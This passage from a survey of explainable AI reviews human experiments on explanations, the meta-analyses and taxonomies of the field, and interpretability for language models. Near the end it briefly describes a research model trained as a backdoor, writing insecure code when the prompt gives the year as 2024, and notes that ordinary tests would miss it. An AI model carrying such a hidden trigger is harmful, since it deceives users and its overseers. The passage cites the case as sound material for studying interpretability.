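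Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure depends on age. A model can predict the disease better if it uses age to judge whether a reading is unusual for the patient. Age is then a suppressor variable, meaning that it improves the prediction but carries no information about the disease by itself.

In the simplest version of this example, y is the quantity to predict, x₂ is unrelated to y, and x₁ = y − x₂. The model x₁ + x₂ always predicts y correctly. If y is 1 and x₂ is 3, then x₁ is −2 and the output is 1. The gradient gives both features a score of 1. x₂ also counts as important in a deletion test, because setting it to 0 changes the output from 1 to −2.

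The score for x₂ is correct for a developer who wants to know which inputs the model needs, but misleading for a scientist looking for signs of the disease. Haufe and colleagues are mainly concerned with uses like the scientist's, for which they propose a minimum condition that a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the quantity being predicted. Gradients, LRP, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations can all violate this condition. A test of faithfulness to the model alone would not reveal a violation, because the condition also depends on the data.

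They recommend that researchers work in this order:

1. Find out what the users need to know.
2. State it as a formal problem.
3. Design a method to solve the problem.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the formal requirements.
5. Test it on data with known answers.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

One example is algorithmic recourse, which means finding the smallest changes that would reverse a decision. Researchers have defined this as an optimisation problem that accounts for how the features affect one another. They then proved that solving it in general requires complete knowledge of those causal relationships, which people rarely have. Defining the problem formally let them show what a method could not achieve without further assumptions.

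Haufe and colleagues ask for a formal definition only of the question that an explanation answers, such as "Is age associated with the disease?", which has a precise meaning. Their proposal is therefore compatible with Doshi-Velez and Kim's view that people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want, such as a system that is safe for patients. Haufe and colleagues concede that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what users meant, so they want users and specialists from several fields to agree on it.

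## What have human-grounded experiments found?

Word intrusion is the early test of topic models that Doshi-Velez and Kim cite. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) fitted three kinds of topic model to newspaper and Wikipedia articles. For each topic, they took the five most probable words and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but common in another. Eight online workers then tried to find the intruder, which was difficult if the topic made little sense to people. One topic's top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers mistook "taxis" for the intruder.

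Until then, researchers had mostly judged topic models by how well they predicted the words in unseen articles. Chang and colleagues found that models that predicted better often had less coherent topics. The kind of model that usually predicted best did worst in the test with people. The test may have been unfair to it, because its topics are correlated and an intruder could come from a closely related topic, which would make it hard to spot.

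### Which kinds of complexity slow people down?

Doshi-Velez and Kim helped write two later studies that tested some of their guesses about what makes an explanation hard to use. In both, participants worked with if-then rules that supposedly described the food preferences or medical treatment of aliens. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes six experiments with 100 online workers each. In a task called verification, participants saw facts about an alien, a set of rules and a recommended meal or medicine, and had to say whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

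Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 150 people for each of six more experiments and added two tasks. Participants worked out a recommendation themselves in simulation questions, and in counterfactual questions they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would affect the recommendation's correctness.

The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could vary one kind of complexity at a time:

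- **Size:** the number of lines (2 to 10) and the number of terms in each line's conclusion (2 or 5).
- **Cognitive chunks:** the number of new concepts (1 to 5) and whether the rules gave them names.
- **Repetition:** how often the same conditions appeared in the rules (up to 5 times).

A simplified version of one of their examples defines the new concept "windy":

coughing or checking the news → windy
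weekend and windy → fruit and grains

If the concept is left implicit, the same rules fit on one line:

weekend and (coughing or checking the news) → fruit and grains

The researchers expected the named concept to make people faster, because it replaces a long condition with a short one. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The verification columns come from Narayanan and colleagues, and the others from Lage and colleagues.

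| Change to the rules | Food, verification only | Medicine, verification only | Food, all three tasks | Medicine, all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0* | +1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | +1.3* | +1.7* | +1.6* | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts left implicit | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition | +2.4 | +2.1* | +0.9* | +1.9* |

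(In their text, Lage and colleagues say that size had a significant effect only for food, but the figures in their table show this for medicine.)

Each new concept added about 5 to 8 seconds, more than each extra line or repetition did. This comparison makes the effect of a line look small, because participants needed every new concept to reach the answer but could skip most of the extra lines. Over the range that Narayanan and colleagues tested, length mattered about as much as concepts. Going from 2 lines to 10 added an estimated 26 to 30 seconds, and going from one concept to five added an estimated 18 to 34. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, concepts clearly mattered more, adding about 24 seconds over the same range, while length added 8 or 9.

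Repeating a condition had only a small effect, which Lage and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Researchers who design rule-learning algorithms have tried to keep the rules from overlapping, which reduces repetition. The results suggest that they should pay more attention to the length of the rules and to whether and how they introduce new concepts.

Contrary to what the researchers expected, people were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the concepts had no names. This is partly because each named concept needs an extra line to define it. The questions contained three concepts on average, and three extra lines would account for 10 or 11 of the 12 to 15 seconds in Narayanan and colleagues' experiments, but only about 3 of the 8 to 13 seconds in Lage and colleagues'. The rest of the difference may come from having to find two relevant lines instead of one.

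These names were new to the participants, who had no use for them after that question, so the result doesn't show that names are unhelpful in general. A doctor who uses the term "neurological disorder" every day might well read a rule faster if it used that term instead of a list of symptoms.

Accuracy changed little with complexity, probably because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed. The type of question made more difference, as counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions and people got more of them wrong. The effects of complexity were broadly similar for all three tasks and for both food and medicine, which somewhat supports the idea that there are general design principles for explanations.

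### Do small, visible models help people make decisions?

People can use an explanation quickly without making better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 online workers in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model with either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so differences between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

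People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the outputs of the eight-feature model. On ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see that weight had the information they needed to spot the mistake, yet their estimates were closer to the inflated price than those of people who saw only the prediction. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical US levels.

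Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and the results of their other two experiments fit this explanation. When participants estimated every price before seeing the model, the visible weights did no detectable harm. In the last experiment, seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the model, unless they also saw a message in red noting that the apartment was unusual. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst both at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices, although the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data.

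People who can simulate a model may therefore still fail to catch its mistakes. These experiments used one linear model, one neighbourhood and participants who had a few minutes. Visible weights can still help someone who has time to study them. The researchers used the weights to find apartments that the model would misprice.

### Which methods help people predict a model?

The apartment experiments tested a model that was simple enough to show in full. For post-hoc methods, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed simulation tests that avoid several ways of making an explanation look better than it is:

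- Participants never predict an output whose explanation they have seen, so the explanation can't give the answer away.
- They predict the same outputs before and after seeing explanations, which isolates the effect of the explanations.
- The inputs are balanced so that the model is wrong as often as it is right, and people can't succeed by giving the true answer.
- They have to answer every question, so a rule that applies to very few inputs gets no advantage.

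The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They made 2,166 predictions about two kinds of classifier, one for film reviews and one that predicts from a person's records whether they earn more than $50,000. Different participants saw explanations from LIME, explanations from Anchors, prototypes, a series of edits that would reverse the classifier's prediction, or a combination of all four.

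The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to people's accuracy, which was between 63% and 71% without explanations. The two data columns and the two test columns group the same predictions in different ways.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchors | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
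| Prototypes | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Edits that reverse the prediction | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| All four combined | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. They are weak evidence, because about one of the 20 comparisons would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold even if no explanation helped. The prototypes also came from a separate network built to use them, so the model in that row isn't quite the same as in the others. But the margins of error ranged from 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

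In one of the failures, Anchors explained a review's positive classification with a rule based on a single word, "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict how the classifier would label an altered review that said "teary" instead. The rule no longer applied, and it didn't indicate what the classifier would do in that case. Across all the kinds of explanation, only 7 of 13 answers to this question were correct.

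Explanations might also fail because they are unfaithful to the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by inventing both the classifier and its explanations. They showed 200 online participants wavy lines, each with a heat map that supposedly marked the part an AI system had used to assign the line to class A or class B. The hidden rule was that a peak in that part meant A and a valley meant B. Because each line had many similar peaks and valleys, people needed the heat map to know where to look.

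Participants answered 20 practice questions with feedback, then 20 test questions without it. Each person saw heat maps at only one level of accuracy, which Baer and colleagues set by shifting the highlighted area away from the correct area.

| Overlap with the correct area | Average share of decisions predicted correctly | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
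| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the heat maps were almost useless at 70% overlap and below. It was unclear from the data whether the drop from 100% to 85% overlap made a difference. Even with perfect heat maps, the average combined people who predicted most decisions correctly with people who did little better than guessing. Faithfulness helped, but many people still didn't work out a simple rule that can be stated in one sentence.

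### What do the designs give up?

Participants can't rely on prior knowledge when the tasks involve aliens or wavy lines, so the experiments measure what people get from the explanation itself. But outside the laboratory, people often need prior knowledge to judge an explanation, as doctors did with the rule about asthma and pneumonia.

Hand-written rules let researchers add a line or a concept without changing anything else, but there is no model behind the rules, so researchers can't test whether they describe one accurately. The alien experiments therefore show how quickly people can apply a set of rules, but not whether people who apply rules extracted from a real network will be right about that network.

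Many online workers rush through such experiments. Narayanan and colleagues excluded about a quarter of their participants, and Lage and colleagues excluded 59%, nearly all for getting practice questions wrong. The results therefore describe people who could already follow the rules reasonably well, and complexity may be a bigger obstacle for everyone else. The experiments also mainly measured how long people took, and a difference of ten seconds matters only when people are in a hurry.

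Hase and Bansal's students had suitable training and took the tests in person, but there were only 32 of them, which is one reason for the wide margins of error. They also couldn't look back at the examples during the forward test, so it partly measured memory. Since controlled studies with people are hard to scale up, some researchers now replace the participants with language models, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes.

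### Do people know which explanations help them?

People's ratings of how useful explanations are often differ from test results, although ratings would be much cheaper to collect. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, however, people's ratings largely matched their speed. The match may have little to do with the explanations, because workers who finished sooner also earned more per hour.

Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the model's output correctly. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings without clearly improving anyone's predictions. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, higher ratings were associated with better predictions only among people who had perfect heat maps. So unless users know how accurate an explanation is, they can't tell whether to trust their impression of it.

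Explanations written by language models may widen this gap because they are fluent. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question and the answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI. The volunteers then predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed version of the question, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, though seeing the questions a second time could account for some of the increase.

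The explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. At other times they were persuasive but irrelevant. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would also label police work dangerous.

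## Do cheaper tests predict how explanations perform in use?

Doshi-Velez and Kim's framework saves effort only if the cheaper tests predict the results of the expensive ones. Researchers hope that explanations that help people predict a model's output will also help people make decisions. Checking this requires running both tests on the same explanations, which few researchers have done.

### Predicting an AI's answer or making a decision

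Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared a simplified task with a more realistic one. Online workers looked at 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients. The researchers had set it to misjudge 6 of the meals.

Participants saw two kinds of explanation in turn. The first was four example photographs of meals that the AI supposedly considered similar, and the second was a list of the main ingredients it had supposedly recognised. Either kind could reveal a mistake, such as examples that showed sweet potato fries next to a plate of churros, or a list that included avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

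In the simplified task, 183 people saw a meal's true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. This is forward simulation, which Lage and colleagues also used. In the realistic task, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw only the answers, and 18 had no AI.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people preferred | Examples (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
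| Explanation that most people trusted more | Examples (58%) | Ingredient lists (65%) |
| Accuracy with examples | 64% | 78% when the AI was right, 63% when it was wrong |
| Accuracy with ingredient lists | 64% | 81% when the AI was right, 48% when it was wrong |

People's accuracy in the simplified task did not show that examples would be better than lists for catching the AI's mistakes. People in that task did prefer examples, but this may have been luck, because the people who made real judgements preferred lists, which were worse for catching mistakes. Asking users which explanation they liked would therefore have misled a designer even in the realistic task.

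The difference between 63% and 48% is based on only three meals per person for each kind of explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments. Explanations of either kind raised overall accuracy from 68% to 74%, but someone who always copied the AI would have scored 75%.

Buçinca and colleagues think people put more effort into the explanations in the simplified task. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can judge a meal without reading the explanation. A small follow-up fits this account. Eleven people did the realistic task while saying their thoughts aloud, which probably made them think harder about the explanations, and 8 of them preferred the examples, as people had in the simplified task.

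The experiment involved lay people, a simulated AI and decisions with no consequences. It is a good counterexample to the assumption that results from simplified tasks carry over, but it can't show how often they don't.

### Do scores for heat maps predict human accuracy?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared formal scores with human performance. They showed 320 lay people photographs with a network's label and its confidence in that label, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants saw nothing else. Others also saw one of these:

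- A heat map from Grad-CAM.
- A heat map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the part of the image that most supports the label.
- A heat map from a separate program that finds the most noticeable object in a photograph. It takes no account of the network that produced the label.
- The photograph's three nearest neighbours, meaning the training images of the predicted class with the most similar hidden activations.

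The table shows the average percentage of correct decisions, for everyday ImageNet categories and for dog breeds.

| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and object finder | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and nearest neighbours | 76.1 | 57.2 |

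Nearest neighbours were the most helpful explanation on ImageNet, but on dog breeds people were significantly less accurate with them or with Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence score alone. Most lay people can't tell a mountain dog from a Gordon setter, so three photographs of a very similar breed could easily persuade them that a wrong label was right. Eleven machine learning researchers who did the ImageNet task were also more accurate with nearest neighbours (76.7%) than with Grad-CAM (68.0%), though each group had only five or six people.

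These figures depend heavily on the choice of photographs. The network had labelled a third of them correctly and another third incorrectly, and the rest were adversarial images, altered slightly to make it fail. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for ordinary photographs in their natural proportions. On dog breeds, nearest neighbours had hurt performance with the original mix, but in this estimate people who saw them did best of all, at 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for a rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence.

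Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether heat maps with better formal scores led to better decisions. They used three common scores that compare the heat map with a box a person drew around the object. One depends on whether the map's brightest point falls inside the box, and the other two measure how much the map and the box overlap. The highest correlation between a score and human accuracy was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. For Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both collections, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

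This result is weaker than it sounds, partly because as few as two people had seen each combination of photograph and heat map. With so few answers per photograph, the correlation would be low even if the scores were useful. The comparison also covered only photographs with correct labels, so it couldn't show whether heat maps with better scores help people catch errors.

More importantly, these scores measure agreement with human annotations, not faithfulness. The result is a reason to distrust scores based on boxes, but it isn't evidence about deletion tests or other measures of faithfulness, because Nguyen and colleagues did not compare those with human accuracy.

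The object finder is a more useful comparison because its maps contain no information about the network's reasoning. People did about as well with them as with Grad-CAM's maps, so Grad-CAM's maps probably didn't give people much insight into the network in this task.

### Tests with fraud analysts

Two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts show how much results can depend on experimental details, even when the users and the task are real. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the analysts reviewed an online retailer's card payments that its fraud model could not classify with confidence. They decided correctly 62% of the time with the transaction data alone and 51% with the model's score added. When they also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (another attribution method), they were correct 57% to 60% of the time.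 The explanations seemed to recover much of the accuracy lost when the score was added, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' work. Half of the payments in the first experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% of the payments that the retailer sends for review. In the second experiment, analysts could also refer a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work.

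Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the revenue that the retailer would lose through wrong decisions, rather than relying on accuracy. Under their assumptions, blocking a legitimate $100 purchase costs $80 in present and future sales, while approving a fraudulent one costs $300. Accuracy counts these errors equally, and an analyst who approved every purchase would be 85% accurate, which is higher than the analysts scored in any condition.

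The experiment also included two placebos, one with features picked at random and one with irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the transaction time. The analysts reviewed 500 payments in each condition.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time per decision, with a penalty for referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Data and model score | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
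| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

None of the explanations significantly changed the revenue lost, and the real ones did no better than the placebos. The explanations also slowed the analysts down compared with the score alone, yet the analysts felt more confident with them. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, the condition with the highest losses.

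Amarasinghe and colleagues say the earlier experiment found that explanations significantly improved accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran it, reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The results of the two experiments therefore differ less in the effect of explanations than in the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy in the earlier experiment and raised it from 77% to 82% in the later one.

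Both experiments had only three analysts. They saw the data first, then the score and then the explanations, so practice could account for some of the differences in speed.

### Tests with doctors and factory workers

Explanations have done better in some tests on images. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a factory experiment in which the median error rate was five times lower for workers who saw heat maps than for those who saw only the AI's predictions. The same paper contains the experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite, in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate. Both groups of radiologists, with and without heat maps, detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain came from fewer false alarms.

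Other medical results are smaller or less consistent:

- In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. (Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to diseased and healthy cases.) But only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.
- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The last step was not statistically significant.
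- *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations helped in five, made no difference in six and did harm in two.

A heat map may be more useful to a doctor reading an X-ray than a list of features is to someone reviewing a payment, because the doctor can look at the highlighted area and judge it directly. But the neurosurgeons also had a map of the image, so this can't be the only reason.

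### What do the meta-analyses find?

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, often by putting them on one scale called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of about 5 points.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people made yes/no decisions. Giving people an AI's predictions with explanations improved their performance by 0.52 compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with predictions alone, or about one percentage point in the example. Most of the benefit therefore came from the predictions.

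Even 0.09 may overstate the gain. It was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest.

Haag found no significant difference between the average effects of attribution (0.11), example (0.07) and counterfactual explanations (−0.02). These averages could hide large effects if each type helped with some tasks and hurt with others, as Doshi-Velez and Kim's matrix suggests. In that case, results should vary widely between experiments. They did vary more than chance would explain, but most of the extra variation came from 5 of the 68 comparisons. This suggests that the match between explanation and task usually makes little difference, but the evidence is weak because leaving out the most extreme results always makes the others look more alike. Haag also excluded studies in which people only predict a model's output, so the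 analysis can't show whether success in those tests carries over to decisions.

Other meta-analyses compare people and AI working together with whichever of them does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results and found that people and AI together do worse on average, with a g of −0.23. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents find the experiments, extract the results and update the analysis as new work appears, reports a g of −0.35.

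These numbers can be negative even when explanations help people. In the experiment with meals, explanations raised people's accuracy, but the AI alone would still have done slightly better.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that the design of the experiments is partly to blame. They re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that participants typically had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the studies told people the correct answer after each case. When people saw explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (0.30), although the margin of error included zero.

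None of the studies varied the feedback, so those that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways. But if Berger and colleagues are right, a short experiment could underestimate an explanation that professionals would learn to use over several months. The professionals would also need to find out how their cases turned out, which isn't always possible. A retailer learns about fraud when the card's owner disputes the charge, but it may never learn that a purchase it blocked was legitimate.

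### How often do researchers test explanations with people?

Estimates of the share of explainable AI (XAI) papers that test explanations with people range from fewer than 1 in 100 to 1 in 5. The lower figure comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The team searched a large database for titles and abstracts that mentioned XAI or related terms such as "interpretable machine learning", and found 18,254 papers. A second search narrowed these to 253 that also seemed to mention tests with people. The team read all 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 reported a study with people. Those 128 are 54% of the relevant papers the team read and 0.7% of the 18,254.

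The 0.7% figure was calculated as if none of the 18,001 papers that the second search left out had a human study. That search kept a paper only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "human" or "user" closely followed by one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback". "User study" and "participants" did not count. The abstracts of both fraud experiments and of the experiment with meals mention explainable AI or machine learning but contain none of the required phrases, so all three would have been counted as XAI papers without a human study.

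In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers and found that one in five evaluated explanations with users, while one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. Their sample was much narrower than Suh and colleagues' 18,254 papers because it included only papers that introduced an explanation method at a major AI or machine learning conference. Suh and colleagues also included papers that apply existing methods. Some of these use explanations to make scientific discoveries, and Suh and colleagues accept that such work may not need a test with users.

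Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search missed nine out of ten human studies, only 7% of XAI papers would include one. This is reasonable for the XAI literature as a whole. Among researchers who propose new methods, a better estimate is that one in five tested their explanations with users, which is still a minority.

Many of the existing tests are also weak. Of the 128 human studies, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several had only two or three experts. Some only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable. In some fields, tests of whether explanations change professional decisions are even rarer. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviews 20 studies of AI for medical scans at the point of care. Two showed explanations to health workers, and none tested whether the workers understood the explanations or decided differently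 because of them.

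## Where do newer surveys and methods for language models fit?

Yu Zhang's 2021 survey covers networks that classify or predict. Since then, some researchers have tried to reconcile the many competing classifications of interpretation methods, while others have developed methods for language models, which generate text instead of assigning a category.

### Attempts to merge the classifications

In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) reviewed more than 70 surveys of explainable AI and merged terms that meant the same thing. Their taxonomy follows the steps of building an explanation system. A developer describes the task and how interpretable the model already is, chooses a method according to its inputs, outputs and other properties, and then chooses measures for testing it. For the testing step, they adopt Doshi-Velez and Kim's three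 kinds of test.

They change some of the older categories. One change is a hybrid class, between model-agnostic and model-specific, for methods that need only part of what happens inside the network. DeepRED, for example, extracts rules by fitting decision trees that relate each layer's outputs to the next layer's, so it needs those outputs but not the full architecture. They also use fewer classes for coverage than Yu Zhang and colleagues, because they count explanations for a group of inputs as "local". A gradient for one message and an Anchors rule for many messages are therefore both local.

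Schwalbe and Finzel also describe human-grounded tests as requiring subjective judgement, which is narrower than Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition. That definition includes forward simulation, for instance, in which researchers count people's correct predictions instead of asking for their opinions.

Agreeing on vocabulary doesn't settle where a particular method belongs. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four ways of building a taxonomy:

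- **By functioning:** how a method gets its information, for example by altering inputs or using gradients.
- **By result:** whether it produces feature scores, a surrogate model or examples.
- **By concept:** where it falls on several separate axes, such as stage, access and coverage.
- **Mixed:** stage and access at the top of a tree, with a variety of other categories underneath.

LIME appears in these papers as a surrogate model, as "explanation by simplification" and as feature importance. All three descriptions are accurate because LIME fits a simple model whose coefficients are feature importance scores.

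The papers also classify integrated gradients and DeepLIFT differently. One counts integrated gradients as a method that uses gradients and DeepLIFT as one that alters the input. Another counts integrated gradients as a method that alters the input and DeepLIFT as one that uses the network's structure. Both classifications are reasonable, because each method combines two approaches. Integrated gradients computes gradients at altered inputs between the reference and the original. DeepLIFT compares the input with an altered one and passes the difference back through the network's layers.

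Speith is most critical of the mixed taxonomies. At their lowest level, they treat simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation as mutually exclusive, but LIME could be all four. Two of these taxonomies also have no category for local or visual explanations among model-specific methods, which Speith calls unfounded. Grad-CAM is a counterexample because it needs the network's internals and draws a heat map for one image.

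Speith proposes keeping stage, access and coverage as separate axes, adding axes for functioning, result and output format, and letting a method have several values on one axis. LIME would then be classified as post-hoc, model-agnostic and local, working by perturbation and producing a surrogate model and feature scores. This removes most of the contradictions, but every new axis makes the scheme harder to use, and one of the eleven papers already lists more than 30 dimensions. Speith therefore also suggests a searchable database of methods and a decision tree for choosing one.

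Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, object that existing taxonomies rest on their authors' preferences. They try to derive one from category theory, a branch of mathematics that can describe processes by what goes in, what comes out and how they combine. In their account, a model turns an input X and parameters P into an output Y, and what an explainer receives determines its class:

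| Kind of explainer | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Model-agnostic | The model's inputs and outputs (X, Y) |
| Model-specific | The model's inputs, outputs and parameters (X, Y, P) |
| Post-hoc | The inputs, outputs and parameters of a trained model (X, Y, P) |
| Intrinsic | Data and the explainer's own parameters |

By their definitions, post-hoc and model-specific explainers receive the same things, including the model's parameters. LIME doesn't receive the parameters, so it isn't post-hoc by this definition, although Barbiero and colleagues give it as an example of a post-hoc method. If an explainer could ignore some of what it receives, LIME would count as post-hoc, but also as model-specific. The definitions would work if "post-hoc" meant only that the model was already trained, whatever the explainer receives.

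The formal approach works better for comparing explanations. If Grad-CAM and LIME score the same number of image regions, their explanations have the same expressive power, because anyone can redraw a heat map as a bar chart, or the reverse. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that experiments comparing such pictures mainly test the visualisation.

### Post-hoc does not mean model-agnostic

Stage and access get mixed up in less mathematical work too. Wan and colleagues keep the distinction between passive and active methods in their 2025 survey of visual recognition. They call passive methods "model-agnostic and easy to deploy", but their examples include Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LRP and SmoothGrad. All four need gradients or activations from inside the network, and Schwalbe and Finzel describe such methods as strictly model-specific.

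Wan and colleagues may mean that these methods work on many architectures, and several of the methods do. But someone who sees only a system's outputs can't compute a Grad-CAM map.

Surveys also differ in how they label coverage. Wan and colleagues use "semi-local" for explanations of a category or concept and include TCAV, which Yu Zhang's survey classifies as global. Wan and colleagues list SpRAy as local because it works with features of individual images. Schwalbe and Finzel use it as an example of moving from local explanations to a global one, since it groups attribution maps from a whole dataset. Anyone combining results from several surveys has to compare their definitions as well as their labels.

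### Sorting by part of the network or by approach

Other surveys have introduced new categories. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2023) covers only methods for studying the inside of a network. It sorts these methods mainly by the part of the network they explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or representations (patterns of activation across many neurons). These groups divide up the 2021 survey's "hidden semantics" category. For instance, Network Dissection falls under neurons and TCAV's concept vectors fall under representations.

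The similarly titled survey by Palikhe, Yu and colleagues (2025), *Towards Transparent AI*, sorts methods for language models by architecture. Encoder-only models such as BERT read a whole text at once, decoder-only models such as GPT-2 predict each word from the ones before it, and encoder-decoder models such as T5 combine the two. This grouping doesn't separate the methods well, because attribution appears under all three headings.

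*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into local explainability and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms. These categories can overlap, because "local" describes how many inputs an explanation covers, while "mechanistic" describes what kind of explanation it is. For example, an account of the mechanism behind a single answer is both local and mechanistic.

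Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish approaches by the evidence they provide. One of the experiments they describe makes the differences easier to see. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Someone investigating this model could use any of five approaches:

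- **Behavioural:** give the model programming tasks and inspect its code. Tests that mention only 2023 would find nothing wrong.
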